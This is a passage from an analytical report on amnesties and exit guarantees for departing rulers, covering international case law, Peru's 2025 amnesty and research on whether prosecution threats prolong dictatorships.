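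Ghana therefore does not prove that an unamendable clause is much stronger, because few people in power had a reason to test its clause. Rawlings's party remained one of the two that alternate in government, and John Atta Mills, the president who accepted the advice in 2012, had been Rawlings's vice-president.

Parliaments can also strengthen the protection after a handover. As popular pressure for change grew in 1993 and 1994, Bolivia's parliament did so by raising the majorities needed to amend or replace the inherited constitution.

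### Pakistan's amendment of 2025

Armies are still obtaining new guarantees. Thailand's 2017 constitution let the ruling junta choose a 250-member Senate, which helped select the prime minister until 2024. In November 2025 Pakistan granted lifetime immunity to its president and current army chief through its 27th constitutional amendment, which parliament passed by a two-thirds majority and President Asif Ali Zardari signed into law (Al Arabiya English, *Pakistan grants lifetime immunity to president, current army chief*, 2025).

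Pakistan's Twenty-seventh Amendment makes the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces, which also gives him command of the navy and air force. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) reports that five-star officers keep their rank, uniform and privileges for life, and have lifetime immunity from arrest and all criminal and civil proceedings. The president also gets lifetime immunity, with some exceptions. According to LEAP Pakistan's *Constitution Twenty Seventh Amendment Act 2025*, removing the Chief of Defence Forces takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, whereas a simple majority of the lower house can remove a prime minister.

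This is not an exit guarantee, because Munir is not giving up power in return. Still, Pakistani officers have reason to want written immunity. In 2019 a court sentenced Pervez Musharraf, the country's last military ruler, to death in absentia for treason. A higher court set the sentence aside, but the Supreme Court restored it in 2024, after he had died.

The amendment also guarantees immunity after retirement, which Min Aung Hlaing lacked under Myanmar's constitution. This might make a Pakistani commander less afraid to retire, but the amendment also gives him more power while he serves. The army obtained all this without a coup, so researchers who counted only coups would miss the change, whereas on Stepan's axes Pakistan moves further towards unequal civilian accommodation.

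The amendment may also make it harder for judges to undo the immunity later. It moves constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that the amendment also strengthens the government's influence over judicial appointments. Anyone who wants the field marshal's immunity read narrowly will probably have to start in the new court.

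## Does international law still allow a regime to amnesty itself?

Pakistani judges may side with the country's field marshal, but its constitution does not bind foreign or international courts. These courts have become much less willing to respect amnesties since the 1990s. In Latin America, the regional human-rights court holds that a state may not amnesty its own agents for torture, killings or disappearances. The law is less settled elsewhere, because no treaty forbids amnesties outright and several courts have left open the possibility that some are lawful.

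### What the treaties require

Several treaties oblige states to prosecute particular crimes. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires them to punish genocide, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 require them to try people for "grave breaches", such as murdering prisoners in a war between states. Under the 1984 Convention against Torture, a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite him or pass the case to its prosecutors, who decide how to proceed as they would for any other serious crime. An amnesty that stops prosecutors from considering the case is hard to reconcile with this duty, even though the convention does not require a conviction. A 2006 treaty imposes a similar duty for enforced disappearance.

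These duties have large gaps. The grave-breaches rules do not cover civil wars. The International Court of Justice held in 2012 that the torture convention's duty to prosecute applies only to acts committed after the treaty took effect for the country concerned. That excludes almost everything the South American juntas did in the 1970s.

*Crimes against humanity* are acts such as murder, torture and enforced disappearance that people knowingly commit as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A single police killing, however cruel, is not one unless it is part of such an attack. These crimes have no general treaty of their own, but in December 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate one.

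One existing treaty, however, encourages amnesties. Under Article 6(5) of the Second Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the authorities must try, when a civil war ends, to grant the "broadest possible amnesty" to people who took part. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as covering the fighting itself but not war crimes. Without an amnesty, a rebel who shoots a soldier in battle can be tried for murder. The Committee bases its reading partly on what a Soviet delegate said during the drafting. The legal scholar William Schabas calls the evidence for it very slender. In the 1990s, courts in El Salvador, South Africa and Chile cited the article when they upheld amnesties.

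The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), adopted in Rome in 1998, does not mention amnesty. According to *The End of Amnesty or Regional Overreach?*, negotiators proposed banning amnesties in both the statute and the disappearance treaty, but states disagreed so deeply that they left the ban out. The ICC may still take a case despite a blanket amnesty if the state is unwilling to prosecute.

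### How the Inter-American Court built its rule

The American Convention on Human Rights mentions amnesty only as something a prisoner sentenced to death may request. The Inter-American Court, which applies the Convention, derived its rule on amnesties from two more general rights, to a hearing before a judge and to an effective remedy in court. In a 1988 case about a disappearance in Honduras, it reasoned that a state cannot secure people's rights unless it investigates and punishes those who violate them. On that view, an amnesty that stops a judge from examining a killing violates the rights of the victim's family.

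*Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001) applied this reasoning to an amnesty. In November 1991 an army death squad killed fifteen people in a building in Lima and seriously wounded four. When Judge Antonia Saquicuray tried to investigate in 1995, President Alberto Fujimori's Congress passed an amnesty. She refused to apply it, so Congress passed a second law ordering the courts to do so. The Inter-American Court held that states may not use amnesties, time limits or similar defences to block the punishment of torture, summary execution or disappearance, because these violate rights that no emergency can suspend. It declared both laws "without legal effects", in the words of CEJIL, a human-rights legal group. Six months later it added that the ruling applied generally, not just to this massacre.

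But the most influential ruling on amnesties came in a case where neither side defended one. Fujimori had fled to Japan four months before the judgment, and the government that replaced him accepted Peru's responsibility.

*Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006) concerned a schoolteacher whom police shot outside his home days after the 1973 coup. The Court classed the killing as a crime against humanity and held that general international law already prohibited such crimes in 1973, so Chile could not amnesty it. Chile argued that its judges had mostly stopped applying the amnesty, but the Court found this insufficient because judges could apply it again while it remained in force. The Court also held that Chile's truth commission could not replace a trial.

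Brazil had a better defence in *Gomes Lund* (2010), the Araguaia case, where it argued that its law was not a self-amnesty because it protected both sides. The Court answered that the law's purpose of leaving grave violations unpunished mattered, not who passed it or who else benefited. Brazil had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in 1998, so the Court could not judge the killing of Maria Lúcia Petit, a guerrilla whose remains experts had identified in 1996. It could still judge the disappearances, because it treated them as continuing. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the Court has since ruled against Brazil in the same way in *Herzog* and in *Leite, Peres Crispim*.

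*Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011) concerned María Claudia García, whom agents seized in Buenos Aires in 1976 while she was pregnant and took to Montevideo. She gave birth there, and her daughter grew up in a policeman's family. The Court held that fundamental rights limit what a majority may decide, so Uruguay's two votes on the Expiry Law could not make it valid.

*Massacres of El Mozote v. El Salvador* (2012) applied the rule to a civil war. Soldiers killed about a thousand villagers in and around El Mozote in December 1981. The two sides made peace in 1992, and parliament passed a general amnesty in March 1993, five days after a truth commission reported. The Court accepted that the Second Protocol encourages amnesties, but held that they cannot cover war crimes or crimes against humanity. It also noted that the peace agreement had called for an end to impunity, so the amnesty was not a concession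 made to secure peace.

A majority of the judges also signed a separate opinion by the Court's president, Diego García-Sayán, written while Colombia was starting talks with its main guerrilla army. He distinguished between amnesties that rulers grant themselves and terms that warring sides negotiate in good faith. When a state negotiates peace, he argued, it must weigh the effect of criminal justice on the victims against the need to end a war that would create more victims. He wrote that it may then give reduced or alternative sentences to those who admit what they did. The opinion shows how a majority thought the rule should work, but it was not part of the judgment, and the Court has never upheld such a settlement for grave crimes.

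### The duty of national judges

The Inter-American Court cannot release or imprison anyone, so in *Almonacid* it announced a duty it calls *conventionality control*. Every judge in a country bound by the Convention must check national laws against the Court's interpretation of it and refuse to apply any that conflict. A provincial judge can thus set aside an amnesty without waiting for parliament or the highest court.

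This gives the Court thousands of potential enforcers, and it suits countries such as Argentina, whose constitution ranks human-rights treaties alongside its own provisions. It is harder to justify where the constitution lets only one tribunal review laws. Critics also object that the Court gave itself this authority, since the Convention requires states to obey judgments only in cases to which they are parties. The Court answers that judges are part of the state, so its treaty obligations bind them too. In practice, as in Chile and Brazil, the result has depended largely on whether national judges were willing to enforce the Court's rulings.

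### What other courts have held

The European Court of Human Rights has gone less far. In *Marguš v. Croatia* (2014), it let Croatia convict an army commander of killing Serb civilians, although a court had earlier dropped the case under an amnesty. It described a "growing tendency" in international law to reject amnesties for grave violations, but left open whether one might be acceptable alongside a reconciliation process or compensation for victims, neither of which Croatia had offered. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights similarly rejects blanket amnesties but accepts that a well-designed conditional one might be lawful.

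The ICC has been the most cautious. In 2019, in a case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the former Libyan ruler, trial-level judges found that amnesties could not cover grave and systematic violations. In 2020 the appeal judges let the case proceed but declined to endorse that finding, and described the law on amnesties as "still in the developmental stage".

Foreign courts are a more immediate problem for a retired general, because a domestic amnesty may not protect him from prosecution when he travels. In 2005 a French court convicted Ely Ould Dah, a Mauritanian captain, of torture despite his country's amnesty, and the European Court of Human Rights let the conviction stand.

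### More trials, and more amnesties

International law can also come from custom, which forms when most states follow a practice because they think the law demands it. Whether custom now forbids amnesties therefore depends partly on what governments do.

The human-rights scholars Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink coined the term *justice cascade* in 2001 for the rapid spread across countries, since the 1970s, of criminal trials of state officials for human-rights violations. Before Greece tried its colonels in 1975, almost no country had prosecuted its own former rulers for such crimes. Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling later counted trials worldwide from 1979 to 2004 and found at least one in more than half of the roughly 85 new or transitional countries. Sikkink argues that trials spread because activists and lawyers carried the idea from one country to the next, and each success made the next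 easier, as when complaints in Spain led to Pinochet's arrest in London.

The count rises steeply, but a case against a single policeman counts much the same as the trial of Argentina's junta. The count also draws on the US State Department's annual human-rights reports, which became longer and more detailed over the period, so some of the growth may come from better reporting.

Legal scholar Louise Mallinder's database of amnesties is the main counter-evidence. Her 2008 book drew on more than 500 amnesties in some 130 countries since the Second World War, and governments have continued to pass them, including for international crimes. In *The End of Amnesty or Regional Overreach?* she accepts that South America has turned away from broad, unconditional amnesties for dictatorships, but she finds little evidence that the rest of the world is following and warns against treating one region's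 history as a global rule.

Her total includes amnesties for deserters, rebels and political prisoners, which nobody thinks unlawful, so it does not show that states are forgiving torture as often as they used to. Trials and amnesties can also increase together, because a country may try a few commanders and pardon thousands of fighters. Nepal's 2024 law allows some amnesties for crimes committed in its civil war but excludes serious violations, and UN bodies welcomed it. On this evidence, customary law probably bars a dictator from forgiving his own crimes against humanity, but it does not clearly bar a negotiated amnesty that imposes conditions on the people it protects.

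### Protection in exchange for the truth

South Africa's amnesty was an exit guarantee for the last white government and its security forces, who wanted protection before they gave up power. The interim constitution of 1993 promised amnesty for political crimes but left the details to the parliament elected the next year. During Nelson Mandela's presidency, that parliament added conditions the generals had not wanted. Each person had to apply individually, show that the act had a political objective and make a full disclosure. Successful applicants escaped both prosecution and civil claims.

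The family of Steve Biko, an activist whom police beat to death in 1977, joined others in challenging South Africa's amnesty. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996, reasoning that without an amnesty, perpetrators would have no reason to tell the truth and the transition itself might not have happened.

Offering amnesty in exchange for confession works only if people who stay silent risk conviction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer considers public disgrace as bad as two years in prison, and that a conviction would bring him twenty. He is better off confessing only if he thinks his chance of conviction is above one in ten. In October 1996 a South African court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and his co-accused of murder, which must have lowered many officers' estimates of that chance. Few generals applied for amnesty. Most of the roughly 7,100 applications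 failed, including many from ordinary prisoners, and the state prosecuted very few people who had been refused or had never applied. The policemen in the Biko case were refused amnesty in 1999 and never stood trial. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether earlier governments had blocked such prosecutions.

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the guerrillas of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) offered a narrower amnesty, backed by the threat of prison. It covered rebellion and related offences, but not crimes against humanity or serious war crimes. Those go to the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court that also tries soldiers. Defendants who admit their responsibility early get five to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison, doing work that repairs some of the harm. Those who admit it late get five to eight years in prison, and those who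 deny the charges and are convicted can get up to twenty. FARC's new party also received ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms.

The court passed its first sentences in September 2025. Seven former FARC leaders received eight years of restrictions and reparative work for a kidnapping policy with more than 21,000 victims. Twelve former soldiers received up to eight years for their part in killing 135 people, most of whom the army had passed off as guerrillas killed in combat. Many victims thought the sentences far too lenient. The ICC's prosecutor had closed a long examination of Colombia in 2021, after concluding that its courts were doing their work. For now, Colombia is the best evidence that reduced punishment can survive international scrutiny.

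Conditions make a deal worth less to the person leaving power. In the example at the start of this report, if confession and restricted liberty cut the value of a protected exit from 60 to 50, the promise must be 89 percent likely to hold instead of 80 percent. Conditions are therefore worth accepting only if they make the promise considerably more likely to survive in court, and the experience of South Africa and Colombia suggests that they can.

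### Peru tries again

Peru, where the Court's rule began, passed a new amnesty in 2025. Congress approved it on 9 July and President Dina Boluarte signed it on 13 August. Human Rights Watch's *Peru Amnesty Bill Signed into Law* (2025) reports that it covers soldiers, police and members of village self-defence committees accused or under investigation over the conflict of 1980 to 2000. It also orders the release of convicted prisoners over 70. The war against the Shining Path and Túpac Amaru rebels killed some 70,000 people. *Peru's president rejects court order on police amnesty* reports that UN experts estimated the law could affect 156 final judgments and 600 ongoing trials.

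The regime of 1995 passed its amnesty laws to protect itself. An elected Congress passed this one a quarter of a century after the events, for men who could no longer threaten anyone. Its supporters say that soldiers who defeated a terrorist movement should not spend their old age in court, but the law does not distinguish combat from massacre, which weakens their argument.

The Inter-American Court tried to stop a separate Peruvian law, 32107, which restored time limits on prosecuting crimes against humanity and war crimes committed before July 2002. According to its order *Caso Barrios Altos y Caso La Cantuta vs. Perú* (2025), the Court told all three branches of the Peruvian state on 1 July 2024 not to let the bill take effect, and Congress approved it three days later. Boluarte and the president of Congress wrote that they remained committed to the Convention but rejected the 2024 order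 as an attack on sovereignty and the separation of powers.

This reply weakens the general rule less than it seems to. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice said that a state which breaks a customary rule while professing respect for it tends to confirm the rule. Peru's leaders disputed whether judges abroad may interrupt a parliament, but they did not claim in that letter that a state may grant amnesty for massacres.

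When the amnesty bill followed in July 2025, the Court's president ordered Peru to go no further with it. Boluarte signed the bill three weeks later. On 21 August the Court heard Gisela Ortiz, a leading voice of the victims for more than three decades, according to WOLA's *Peru's Impunity Law Closing the Circle of Impunity*. Her brother Enrique was among the nine students and a professor whom a military death squad took from La Cantuta University in 1992. The full Court ratified its president's order on 3 September, according to a notice from the Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos (2025). In October the Court held that both laws breached its earlier judgments, and at least five Peruvian judges refused to apply them that year, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Peru 2025*.

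Peru's highest courts disagree. In November 2025 four of the seven magistrates on the Constitutional Tribunal voted to reject a challenge to the law on time limits (Tribunal Constitucional (2025)). Striking down a law takes five votes, so the law remained in force.

A year later, the Supreme Court refused to apply either law to the killing of villagers at Cayara in May 1988. Saldarriaga Valverde (2026), in *¿Por qué la Corte Suprema inaplicó las leyes de amnistía*, reports that the court treated the killings as crimes against humanity, to which neither an amnesty nor a time limit on prosecution can apply. It held that the Tribunal's ruling did not bind other judges because it had only four votes. The Supreme Court confirmed sentences of fifteen years for two officers and eight years for sixteen soldiers. It also annulled the acquittal of José Valdivia Dueñas, the general who had commanded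 the area, and ordered a new trial.

All seven magistrates have now voted on the amnesty itself, the last two on 2 December 2026 (Martinez (2026), in *Peru Court Casts All Votes on Amnesty Law*). One of them, Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse, promised a ruling before the end of the year but did not reveal the result (Chávez Cardoza (2026), in *Ley de Amnistía*). Five votes against the law would end it. If neither side gets five votes, the challenge fails, but under the Supreme Court's reasoning judges can keep refusing to apply the law. Five votes for the law would be the worst result for the victims, because judges would then have to disobey either the Tribunal or the Inter-American Court.

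Peruvian judges who reject the Tribunal's position already take a risk. Crónica Viva's *Corte IDH* reports that in June UN experts objected to disciplinary proceedings against judges who had applied international human-rights law. In September the Tribunal's then president, Luz Pacheco, said that Peru need not comply just because the Inter-American Court says so (Correo's *Luz Pacheco* (2026)).

Congress can also protect officers without voting for an amnesty, by defining crimes against humanity narrowly. In July 2026 it added these crimes to the penal code, which looks like compliance with international law. Human-rights groups object that the text adds requirements missing from the ICC's statute and could help to close old cases (Yaya, 2026, *Congreso aprueba en segunda votación incorporar los delitos de lesa humanidad*).

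### What a ban takes off the table

The best argument for the ban, which also applied to Uruguay's votes, is that the people who agree to an amnesty are mostly giving up somebody else's claim. When a junta and an opposition party negotiate, the families of the dead are usually absent altogether. A ban can also help the opposition in the talks, because its negotiators can truthfully say they have no authority to promise impunity for torture. The talks can then move on to pensions, budgets and ranks.

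The argument against banning amnesties is that future victims have no say either. A government may have to keep fighting a war it could have ended by forgiving a rebel commander, because the law forbids the offer, and the people killed as a result never get to weigh his punishment against their lives. Uganda's Amnesty Act of 2000 brought thousands of fighters out of the bush, many of whom rebels had abducted as children. The threat of trial would have given them a reason to stay.

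Sierra Leone's experience partly supports both sides. Its 1999 peace agreement pardoned all combatants, including Foday Sankoh, whose rebels were notorious for cutting off people's hands. The UN's representative signed it with a handwritten note that the amnesty did not cover international crimes. Within a year the rebels had taken hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage, and in 2004 a special court set up with the UN ruled that the amnesty did not stop it from trying the leaders. The pardon did not secure peace, but it is hard to blame the UN's note for that, since the rebels broke the agreement long before any court existed to try them.

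A negotiator can still lawfully offer amnesty for rebellion or for the coup itself, lighter sentences for those who confess, and safety for the many officers who committed no grave crimes. He cannot credibly offer blanket protection to the men who ordered the killings. Those men may still command the troops, and O'Donnell and Schmitter expected them to resist a transition hardest.

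## Does the threat of prosecution make dictators cling to power?

A ruler who ordered killings and still commands the troops can no longer count on a lawful promise that nobody will ever try him. This may be why some rulers refuse to leave, but people often argue for or against that claim with evidence about two others. One is that the threat of trial deters rulers from committing crimes in the first place. The other is that amnesties help a new democracy or a peace settlement last. All three claims could be true at once, because the first concerns a dictator who has already ordered killings, the second a dictator deciding whether to open fire, and the third an elected government after the handover.

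### Exile before and after 1998

Exile used to offer a way around the commitment problem, because a ruler who distrusted his successors could go where they could not reach him. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (2017), 52 countries have hosted at least one ousted dictator, and the United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France have each hosted five or more. Idi Amin, whose regime in Uganda killed about 300,000 people, spent his retirement in Saudi Arabia.

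Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, asks whether the justice cascade, the spread of prosecutions of leaders for human rights abuses, has closed off exile. He compares leaders who presided over atrocities with leaders who did not, before and after Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998. Before the arrest, the two groups went into exile at virtually identical rates. Since then, leaders who presided over atrocities have been about six times less likely to do so than the others.

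In an early draft, *The Price of Justice* (2014), Krcmaric counts each leader once for every year in office, which produces 5,257 cases from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. He treats a leader as culpable from the year state agents began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians. He also controls for the intensity of any civil war, attempted revolutions, democracy and the leader's closeness to the West in UN votes.

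The draft put the gap after 1998 at more than seven times, and the published version put it at six. Both estimates are imprecise because leaders seldom go into exile. Within the draft's margin of error, culpable leaders could be anywhere from one and a half to about forty times less likely to flee.

The end of the Cold War might explain the change, so Krcmaric repeated the earlier comparison using only the years 1989 to 1997. Atrocities still made no detectable difference. This supports his case, but with so few exiles in those nine years, the comparison could detect only a large effect. He also cannot say exactly what changed in 1998. In the draft he credits Pinochet's arrest and dismisses the ICC's statute, because the court could not try anyone for crimes committed before 2002. In his 2020 book, *The Justice Dilemma*, he counts both as the turning point.

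A more serious problem is that exile is only one way of leaving power, so six times fewer exiles does not mean six times fewer departures. A ruler who hands over power and stays at home under an amnesty, as Pinochet did in 1990, counts in these data as not having gone into exile, as does a president who dies in office.

Krcmaric's evidence on civil wars is more directly relevant. In his book he reports that since 1998 a war has been half as likely to end if a culpable leader is in power. The draft's version of this test covers only 94 pairs of governments and rebel groups. In the draft's data, culpable leaders also fought somewhat longer wars before 1998, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference between the two periods could be due to chance as well, so this result is weaker than the one on exile.

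Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, similarly finds that the ICC's active involvement can give leaders a reason to keep fighting, mainly where they have little to fear from courts at home.

### Trials in neighbouring countries

*Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2015) examines whether a dictatorship becomes less likely to democratise when its neighbours prosecute officials for human-rights abuses. Neighbours' trials are sensible to study because a dictator can usually stop trials at home but has little control over a court across the border.

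Escribà-Folch and Wright find that personalist regimes are less likely to democratise when their neighbours hold human rights trials, but they find no such effect in other dictatorships. They attribute the difference to the personalist ruler having no party or army to protect him after the handover. In the exit inequality, the trials lower his estimate of q, the chance that a promise will hold, more than they lower a general's.

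In *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?*, an earlier version of this work, Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011) also checked whether trials in neighboring countries affect the chance that one dictatorship gives way to another. They found no relationship, which fits their argument because courts usually punish former dictators after a transition to democracy.

The main weakness is that personalist rule is used as a proxy for weak guarantees, but personalist regimes differ in other ways too. They may have no organised group with which an opposition could negotiate. A personalist ruler surrounded by countries that are trying their former officials has also outlasted many neighbouring rulers, so he may have been unusually stubborn to begin with.

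### When the opposition has crimes of its own

An opposition that has killed civilians needs an amnesty too, so its promise to respect one is easier to believe than the same promise from an opposition with a clean record, which loses much less by breaking its word. Nalepa and Powell (2016), in *The Role of Domestic Opposition and International Justice Regimes in Peaceful Transitions*, argue that a strong ICC undermines such promises because neither side can guarantee what the court will do.

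Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) summarises a study that tests the argument on data from 1998 to 2007. The study treats the International Criminal Court as strong where a country and its neighbours have ratified the court's statute. Where the court was weak, the probability that a culpable dictator left office rose from around 50 percent to over 90 percent as the number of civilians killed by the opposition rose from zero to 12,623. Where it was strong, the probability stayed only slightly above zero, however many civilians the opposition had killed.

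The numbers look too stark to use as forecasts. States began ratifying the statute only in 1999 and the court opened in 2002, so the cases with a "weak" court come disproportionately from the early years. Countries also choose whether to ratify. James Hollyer suggested in The Monkey Cage (2011) that an autocrat who exposes himself to prosecution may be signalling that he intends to hold on to office, which discourages his opponents. Such a ruler would be unlikely to leave whatever the court did.

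Still, the idea of mutual protection is plausible. It has the unsettling implication that dictators are most likely to trust an amnesty when their opponents are also responsible for killings.

### Four exits and a failed negotiation

The threat of trial did not keep Charles Taylor in power in Liberia, because he was losing a civil war and thought he had a safe place to go. In June 2003, while he was attending peace talks in Ghana, a UN-backed court in Sierra Leone announced charges against him over his part in Sierra Leone's war. Two months later, with rebels attacking his capital, he resigned and flew to Nigeria, whose president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had said he would not hand Taylor to an international court.

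Charles Taylor was wrong to rely on Nigeria's promise of protection. Human-rights groups and Western governments, some of which had helped to arrange his departure, pressed Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, to give him up, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until he did. Nigeria agreed to do so in March 2006, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone later sentenced Taylor to fifty years. Krcmaric explains that such promises are weak because a former ruler is of little use to his host, so even modest pressure can make protecting him more trouble than it is worth.

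The ruler in the invented example at the start of this report will leave only if he thinks a haven is at least 80 percent likely to be safe (q = 0.8). If Taylor's arrest lowered other rulers' estimates from 90 to 70 percent, some who would have left in 2003 would have stayed in 2007. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought on in 2011 although several states offered him sanctuary, and rebels killed him that October. An ICC warrant was one reason to distrust those offers, but he had ruled for four decades and may never have meant to leave.

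The most suggestive case is that of Yahya Jammeh in the Gambia. He lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow and unexpectedly conceded the next day. Within a week, a senior figure in Barrow's coalition told *The Guardian* that Jammeh would be prosecuted, probably within a year. Jammeh rejected the result two days after the interview appeared. But the electoral commission had just corrected its count and cut Barrow's winning margin by more than half, which gave Jammeh another reason to reject the result, or at least a pretext.

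Yahya Jammeh flew to Equatorial Guinea, which has not joined the ICC, after West African troops entered The Gambia in January 2017. The UN, the African Union and the region's governments promised in a declaration to work for his safety and his right to return, though the declaration gave him no amnesty. The threat of trial may have delayed his departure by six dangerous weeks, but it did not keep him in office once his neighbours were ready to use force. A truth commission later found his government responsible for some 250 deaths and recommended his prosecution. He would still count as a leader without atrocities under Krcmaric's threshold of 1,000 civilians killed.

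Yemen's Ali Abdullah Saleh got a better promise than Taylor or Jammeh. After months of protests he signed an agreement in November 2011 to step down, and in January 2012 parliament gave him full immunity. Nobody prosecuted him, and he stayed in Yemen as head of his party, with many soldiers still loyal to his family. He then allied himself with the Houthis, a rebel movement he had fought for years. The Houthis took the capital in September 2014 and killed him in December 2017, days after he turned against them.

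Saleh's immunity held, but the settlement collapsed. Immunity addressed his fear of trial, but it also left him free to try to regain power, and his opponents had no way to make his protection depend on good behaviour. Sending him abroad might not have solved this, since Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue in *I'll Be Back?* that exiled leaders can destabilise their home countries.

In a telephone call with President Donald Trump in November 2025, Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro offered to leave power in return for a full legal amnesty for himself and his family and an end to US sanctions and the ICC's case, according to people who described the call to Reuters. Trump refused most of these terms but gave him a week to leave for a country of his choice. Maduro stayed, and in January 2026 US forces seized him in Caracas and flew him to New York, where he pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking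 charges. If the account of the call is accurate, protection from trial was one of his main terms. That does not prove he would have left if Trump had agreed, since a ruler can deliberately make demands that will be refused.

Syria's Bashar al-Assad complicates the argument that the threat of prosecution closes off exile. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, named him with Gaddafi and Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Ivory Coast, as a ruler who preferred to cling to power. In December 2024, as rebels reached Damascus, Assad fled to Moscow. French and Syrian judges issued warrants for him in 2025, but Russia did not hand him over. A culpable leader can evidently still go into exile if his host does not mind foreign pressure. Assad left only in the last hours of his regime, after more than thirteen years of war. This is what one would expect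 from Krcmaric's argument, but he may also have stayed because Russia had helped him win most of that war.

### Does the threat prevent crimes?

A dictator who wants to be able to leave power safely has a reason not to commit atrocities. In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, Sikkink and Kim (2009) compared 100 countries that had gone through a transition to test whether trials reduce repression. Countries that prosecuted officials for human-rights abuses were less repressive than those that did not, and repression was lower the more years of prosecutions a country had. Repression was also lower where more neighbours had held trials, which suggests that officials learn from what happens across the border.

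Sikkink and Kim count indictments, arrests and extraditions as well as completed trials, because detention, legal bills and disgrace harm the accused even without a conviction. Research on ordinary crime partly supports them, as it suggests that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. That likelihood was close to zero for heads of state before the 1970s. They cite one count of 43 human-rights prosecutions of heads of state from 1990 to mid-2008.

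Truth commissions cannot punish anyone, yet countries that held them also improved. Sikkink and Kim conclude that public condemnation matters as well as the fear of prison. But trials and commissions may both happen in countries that were already becoming less violent. Sikkink and Kim used several statistical models to deal with this problem, but the models may not fully solve it because governments do not choose at random whether to put their generals on trial.

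Their sample also omits dictatorships that have not yet fallen, so it cannot show whether trials keep sitting dictators in office or make them less repressive. Hollyer, Escribà-Folch and Wright all raised similar objections when Sikkink summarised the results in *The New York Times* in September 2011. Escribà-Folch and Wright added that the two findings are compatible, because a greater risk of punishment for repression may restrain officials in a new democracy and also make a neighbouring dictator more afraid to leave office.

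Krcmaric finds that leaders in office since 1998 have been less than a sixth as likely to begin a mass killing as earlier leaders were. This evidence is weaker than his evidence on exile, which compares culpable leaders with others in the same years. Because he is comparing two periods here, other changes in the 1990s, including the end of superpower support for client regimes, could account for part of the drop.

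He calls the combination a "justice dilemma", in which the same threat that discourages atrocities also makes those who commit them fight on. The threat should work best on a ruler who has not yet committed atrocities. Once a ruler expects to spend the rest of his life in prison, a second massacre adds little to his punishment and may keep him in power.

### Do amnesties help democracy or peace to last?

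Researchers who study new democracies have long disagreed about amnesties. Some argue that they are a necessary evil because trials provoke officers who can still do damage. Others argue that impunity encourages further abuse. In *Behind Bars and Bargains*, Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) tested these views with a new database of trials, amnesties and other measures.

The researchers find that, in the long run, prosecutions are associated with less political imprisonment, torture, unlawful killing and disappearance. Amnesties are associated with better protection of civil and political rights, such as free speech, free assembly and free elections. They conclude that both policies can potentially help, and that a country need not choose between them.

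Dancy and colleagues improve on earlier work in two ways. They use finer measures, whereas many earlier studies recorded only whether a country had held trials or passed an amnesty, which put Argentina, with hundreds of defendants, in the same class as South Korea, with a handful. They also model what leads a government to choose trials or amnesty, since an army's strength can affect both that choice and what follows.

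Statistical corrections cannot fully remove that problem. A negotiated handover may produce both an amnesty and a parliament in which the old regime's supporters compete for votes, and the parliament could be what protects civil rights. The study covers only new democracies, so it cannot show whether the offer of an amnesty brought about the handover.

The evidence that amnesties end wars is less favourable. Dancy and colleagues cite newer research, including Dancy's own work on civil wars, that challenges the idea that blanket amnesties resolve violent conflict. Yemen and Sierra Leone are consistent with that research, since in both countries men with an amnesty went back to fighting within a few years.

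This evidence does not support the strongest claims on either side. Neither trials nor amnesties appear to destroy new democracies as a rule. In Chile, judges began to convict officers while the amnesty decree was still formally in force, and democracy survived both the convictions and the decree.

### What the data leave out

Rulers who expect a trial differ from other rulers even before any court becomes involved. They have usually faced stronger opposition, built larger security forces and surrounded themselves with men who share their guilt and would resist a deal. Any of these could keep them in office. Since 1998, the threat of trial may also have deterred cautious leaders from killing. If so, those who still commit atrocities will be the reckless ones, who would have been less inclined to flee anyway. Krcmaric tested for this by estimating the decisions to kill and to flee together,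 and his result held. But the test requires factors that affect killing and not flight, and one of those he used, ethnic division, could plausibly affect both.

The small number of exiles adds to the uncertainty. If, to use invented figures, 2 percent of culpable leaders went into exile each year under the old rules, we would expect four exiles in a later period containing 200 such leader-years. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about a 9 percent chance of seeing one or none, and one more exile would noticeably change the estimate.

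The threat of prosecution is hardest to measure where it works best. A president who refuses to order troops to shoot because he fears prosecution in The Hague looks in the data like any other leader with a clean record. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali did not use overwhelming force against the protests of 2010 and 2011, and he fled to Saudi Arabia, where he lived until he died. If fear of prosecution restrained him, his exile was a success for international justice, but in the statistics it only widens the gap between leaders who can leave and leaders who cannot.

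### Which rulers the effect fits best

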